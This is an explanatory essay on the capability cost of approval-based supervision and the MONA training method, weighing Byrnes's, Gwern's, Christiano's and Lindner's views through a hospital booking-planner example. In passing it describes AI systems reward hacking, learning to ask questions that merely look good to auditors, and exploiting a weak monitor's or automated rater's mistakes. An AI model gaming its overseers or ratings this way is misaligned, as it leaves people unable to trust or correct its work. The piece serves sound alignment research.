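Steven Byrnes makes the most pessimistic case in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. The "alignment tax" is how much less powerful a company's AI would be than a rival's if the company insisted on approval-based planning and the rival allowed anything that worked. Once AI is capable enough for alignment to matter most, Byrnes expects this tax to be very high and "potentially infinite", meaning that the AI couldn't do anything significant. He gives three reasons.

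One problem is that the auditor lacks the context the AI has built up during the project. Suppose an AI is designing an airplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't worked through the design can't tell. Byrnes's AI chooses each proposal only by how it would look in an audit, so the auditor has to be able to tell the useful question from a thousand or a million similar ones. Byrnes expects the project to go worse than if the boss did it herself, unless the audits are so thorough that she is redoing much of the work.

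The auditor also can't tell what the AI needs to find out. In Byrnes's example, an AI working on lidar, a laser-based sensor for cars, says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit on laser intensity and asks to buy a safety standard for $225. It may really be unsure, or it may already know the answer and have learned that such requests score well. The auditor can check whether she would be unsure herself, but she and the AI may know different things. So training can produce an AI that asks questions that look useful to the auditor, but not one that asks in order to clear up its own confusion.

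In the earlier example of the extra clinic, a phone call to the scanner engineers would raise the planner's chance of choosing the right day from 50% to 100% if the planner doesn't know the date, and would add nothing if it does. The manager has to give the call the same rating in both cases because she can't tell whether the planner knows the date. She might approve a routine call that nobody needed or reject an odd question that would have saved the project, and either mistake could hurt the hospital.

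The remaining reason for the capability loss is that the AI can't take actions that are good for reasons no human can follow, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Byrnes quotes expert commentators on AlphaGo's style: "our teachers would slap our wrists." He grants that long, AI-assisted audits would reduce this loss but not eliminate it, and that people may decide to accept it.

### What the pessimistic case assumes

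As in his argument about goals, Byrnes has in mind an AI that learns mainly by trial and error, with one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how much reward they will bring. He warns that his conclusions might not hold for language models, and that his complaints may have good answers he hasn't found. In 2023, he also thought the tax might be zero or even negative, because AI systems at the time weren't much good at working things out or learning from their mistakes. This is less reassuring now that people have started giving agents whole projects.

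The assumption about how the AI learns matters most to the argument about context. If an AI learned to do useful work only from the audits, the audits would have to pick out the one useful question. But a language model has already learned from a lot of human work before anyone starts rating its steps. In MONA's coding experiment, the model kept writing reasonably varied tests, even though the researchers had asked the rater to check only whether each test was valid and correct. This is weak evidence against Byrnes, because Lindner told Filan that the main reason was probably the rater's own slight preference for more thorough tests.

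A weaker version of his claim could still hold for language models. If the overseer can't tell good work from mediocre work, approval provides little training signal for improvement and may leave the planner about as skilled as it was at the start, while training on results could keep improving it.

A written record would also give the manager context. If the hospital's planner starts every call from notes that the staff can read, with no hidden memory, the manager can look up whatever it has learned during the project. She still has to read the notes, and they don't show what the model learned before the project began, so they would help her more with questions about the scanner's dates than with questions about laser physics.

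### How approval can do better than imitation

The simplest way to get safe plans would be to train the planner to copy the manager, but then it could at best do as well as she does. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can do better. Let $\pi$ be an expert's policy, and let $v_{\pi}(s)$ be the total reward the expert would expect to earn from situation $s$ onwards. Suppose the approval for an action is the expert's expected reward if the expert took over immediately afterwards. MONA then chooses

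$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s_i) = \arg\max_{a} \; \Big( r^{I}(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[v_{\pi}(s_{i+1})\big] \Big)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward. The expert's own choice is one of the available actions, so MONA never has to pick anything that scores worse by this measure. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the policy improvement theorem, then guarantees that MONA's policy earns at least as much in total as the expert's from every starting point.

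The gain can be large. In the booking example, each of the manager's 20 steps works 95% of the time, so she completes the project 36% of the time. Suppose that at every step the planner can suggest an alternative that she wouldn't have thought of but can judge correctly, and that works 99% of the time. At the first step, she would rate her own method at 36 and the alternative at 37, because she imagines finishing the other 19 steps in her usual way. The planner therefore takes the alternative. If this happens at all 20 steps, the project succeeds with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%.

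The theorem assumes exact ratings. But a difference of little more than one point decides the first step, and a real manager's ratings probably wouldn't be that precise. If they varied by ten points from day to day, she would often choose the worse option, and much of the improvement would disappear.

This form of approval also misses plans in which one step is useful only because of a later step the expert would never take. Suppose the planner could spend a week recoding every clinic's appointment types and then move all the bookings in a single import. The manager wouldn't know how to do the import, so if she rates the recoding by how well she would do afterwards, it looks like a wasted week. She can instead rate it by how well the planner would do afterwards, but only if she understands what the planner intends to do.

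Lindner is optimistic that overseers will often understand. He told Filan that he finds research proposals far easier to evaluate than to write, and that students often bring him excellent ideas he wouldn't have had. He therefore expects that researchers' feedback could train an AI to be considerably better at research than they are. His example only partly answers Byrnes, because research proposals are written to explain their purpose to newcomers, and an email to a bolt supplier in the fourth month of a project usually isn't.

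Overseers can also get better at judging. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Christiano described starting with a person who is smarter than the AI being trained. As the AI improves, the person uses several copies of it as assistants, in the hope that this combined overseer always stays smarter than the system it is training. If that worked, the limit set by the overseer would rise with the planner's ability. In the booking example, a manager who had learned the 99% methods would judge the next round of suggestions by a higher standard.

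Approval-based planning may not work for every problem. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) considered a related design, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help. He thought it should be able to compete as long as people can always break a hard task into easier ones. If some tasks need flashes of insight that can't be reproduced this way, the design would fall short on them. Approval-based planning probably would too, though less severely, because an overseer could recognize some insights that she couldn't produce.

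### When the MONA authors would use it

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, MONA, can exceed human performance but will "almost by definition" earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. Lindner adds that MONA won't match the best systems that outcome training could produce with luck or a well-specified reward, but he hopes it would still be good enough for jobs such as automating alignment research.

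The MONA paper considers the method most valuable when people can measure outcomes only imperfectly and don't trust themselves to evaluate every step an agent takes. It describes MONA as probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. The first version of the paper explicitly recommends against training those systems with MONA, because the harm a strange strategy could cause was still limited. The paper advises developers to improve their monitoring first and patch reward hacking when they find it.

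They make an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect. A hospital, for example, could use MONA for the planner that handles cancer referrals and ordinary training for the one that orders stationery.

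A developer who follows this advice gives up some performance now to protect against hacks that people can't yet detect. The MONA paper predicts that this trade will become worthwhile as systems get more capable, but it doesn't say how to tell when that has happened. Waiting for a clear failure would be risky, because MONA is meant for failures that people don't notice.

### Competition from agents trained on results

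A company may be unable to wait or accept a slower method if its rivals don't do the same. Christiano gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. The operators can either approve it and see whether the results are good, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done. He thought competition was the main reason people would find it hard to be patient. Without it, he guessed, the alignment problem might still be about a third as large, because people want the benefits of new technology soon.

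Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which act for themselves will beat systems that only advise, partly because they are faster. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. The same limit would apply to the hospital. Suppose each booking step takes the planner and staff 30 minutes, and the manager another ten minutes to review. If better software cuts the 30 minutes to three, a step takes 13 minutes instead of 40, and the manager's review accounts for more than three quarters of that time.

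Human judgment may also stop improving the plans. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A manager who overrules a much better planner could likewise make its plans worse.

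Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. He offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it could choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, so it leaves out any harm that the performance measure misses.

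Most of this second argument applies to a ban on agents more than to approval scoring. Arthur is an agent, and Hugh can approve of his running an experiment or thinking for longer. A planner trained with MONA can read Monday's figures and change its advice, but it can't learn from the eventual results which of its earlier steps were worth taking, except through an overseer who has noticed the same thing. The argument about speed also depends on the design. In Karnofsky's version, most proposals go ahead without an audit, so the AI could work nearly as fast as any other agent. The hospital would lose time mainly if it required a person to approve each step in advance, but that requirement is also what would protect its patients.

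Developers already use something like approval when they train chatbots on human ratings. Lindner points out that they typically optimize a single response, which makes the method "kind of MONA already". Training for longer tasks works differently. He said in 2025 that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, often received a reward only at the end. When developers did reward individual steps, they typically still trained the model to maximize the total. A developer who switched to MONA might let an agent work for an hour and rate its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

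The popularity of training on results shows that it is convenient and works well where a computer can check the answer. We can't infer from this how much worse approval would do, because companies would have reason to choose the cheaper method even if both produced equally good systems. Hubinger distinguishes *training competitiveness*, whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a training method without losing that lead, from *performance competitiveness*, whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. Approval could fail the first test because ratings cost too much, and still pass the second.

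### Which costs have researchers measured?

The losses are easier to assess separately, because different changes would reduce them and the evidence for them differs.

| What the hospital gives up | What would reduce the loss | Evidence on its size |
|---|---|---|
| Good steps that the manager can't recognize | Better tools and more time for judging | A few small experiments, mostly with flawed rewards |
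| Agents that she rejects | Tighter limits on agents, or repeated calls to the planner | None |
| Time spent on ratings and reviews | Sampling, or a learned model of her ratings | Counts of labels and reviews, but no full comparison |

MONA's experiments come closest to measuring the loss of good steps. The loss looks small, because the extra reward under ordinary training came from unwanted hacks. But the researchers chose tasks where the reward was wrong, so the results can't show what MONA would lose where the reward was right. Heath's 11.9% success rate with a learned overseer looks like a large loss, though the short training run may explain much of it.

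Filan suggested that it would be more informative to train a program like AlphaGo, using a good amateur's judgement as its approval, and see how far it surpassed the amateur. Since Go has an exact score, any shortfall against ordinary training would be a real loss of skill. Lindner liked the idea and thought a graduate student could do it with open-source versions of AlphaGo, although the computing might be expensive. He most wanted tests in realistic settings, and acknowledged that nobody would try to build a good coding agent the way the MONA experiment did.

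Nobody has measured the loss from doing without agents. The booking project's fall from 95% to 36% is calculated from assumed figures. A real hospital might lose much less, because staff who consulted the planner after each step could match the agent's success rate. It would lose nothing if the manager approved of the agent. The loss therefore comes more from her judgement than from the scoring method, and if she is right to disapprove of the agent, she may be glad to accept it.

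Human time is the easiest loss to measure, but the available figures don't give a total. Lindner expects that collecting approval will probably cost more than MONA saves in computation, but in some of his team's experiments MONA also found good first steps more easily, which could reduce the training it needs. Lightman and colleagues used 800,000 step labels for mathematics alone. If each label took the manager's ten minutes, that would be about 133,000 hours, or more than 70 years of full-time work. Most mathematical steps take far less than ten minutes to check, and a learned model could supply most of the ratings, but some steps in a long hospital project would take much longer.

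Reducing one loss can increase another. If the manager spends an afternoon with an AI assistant on every unusual proposal, she will recognize more of the good ones but have less time for everything else. If she hands routine approvals to software, she gets that time back, but the planner can exploit the software's mistakes. If she lets an agent do the whole project, she saves the most time and may get the best results, but she no longer judges the steps.
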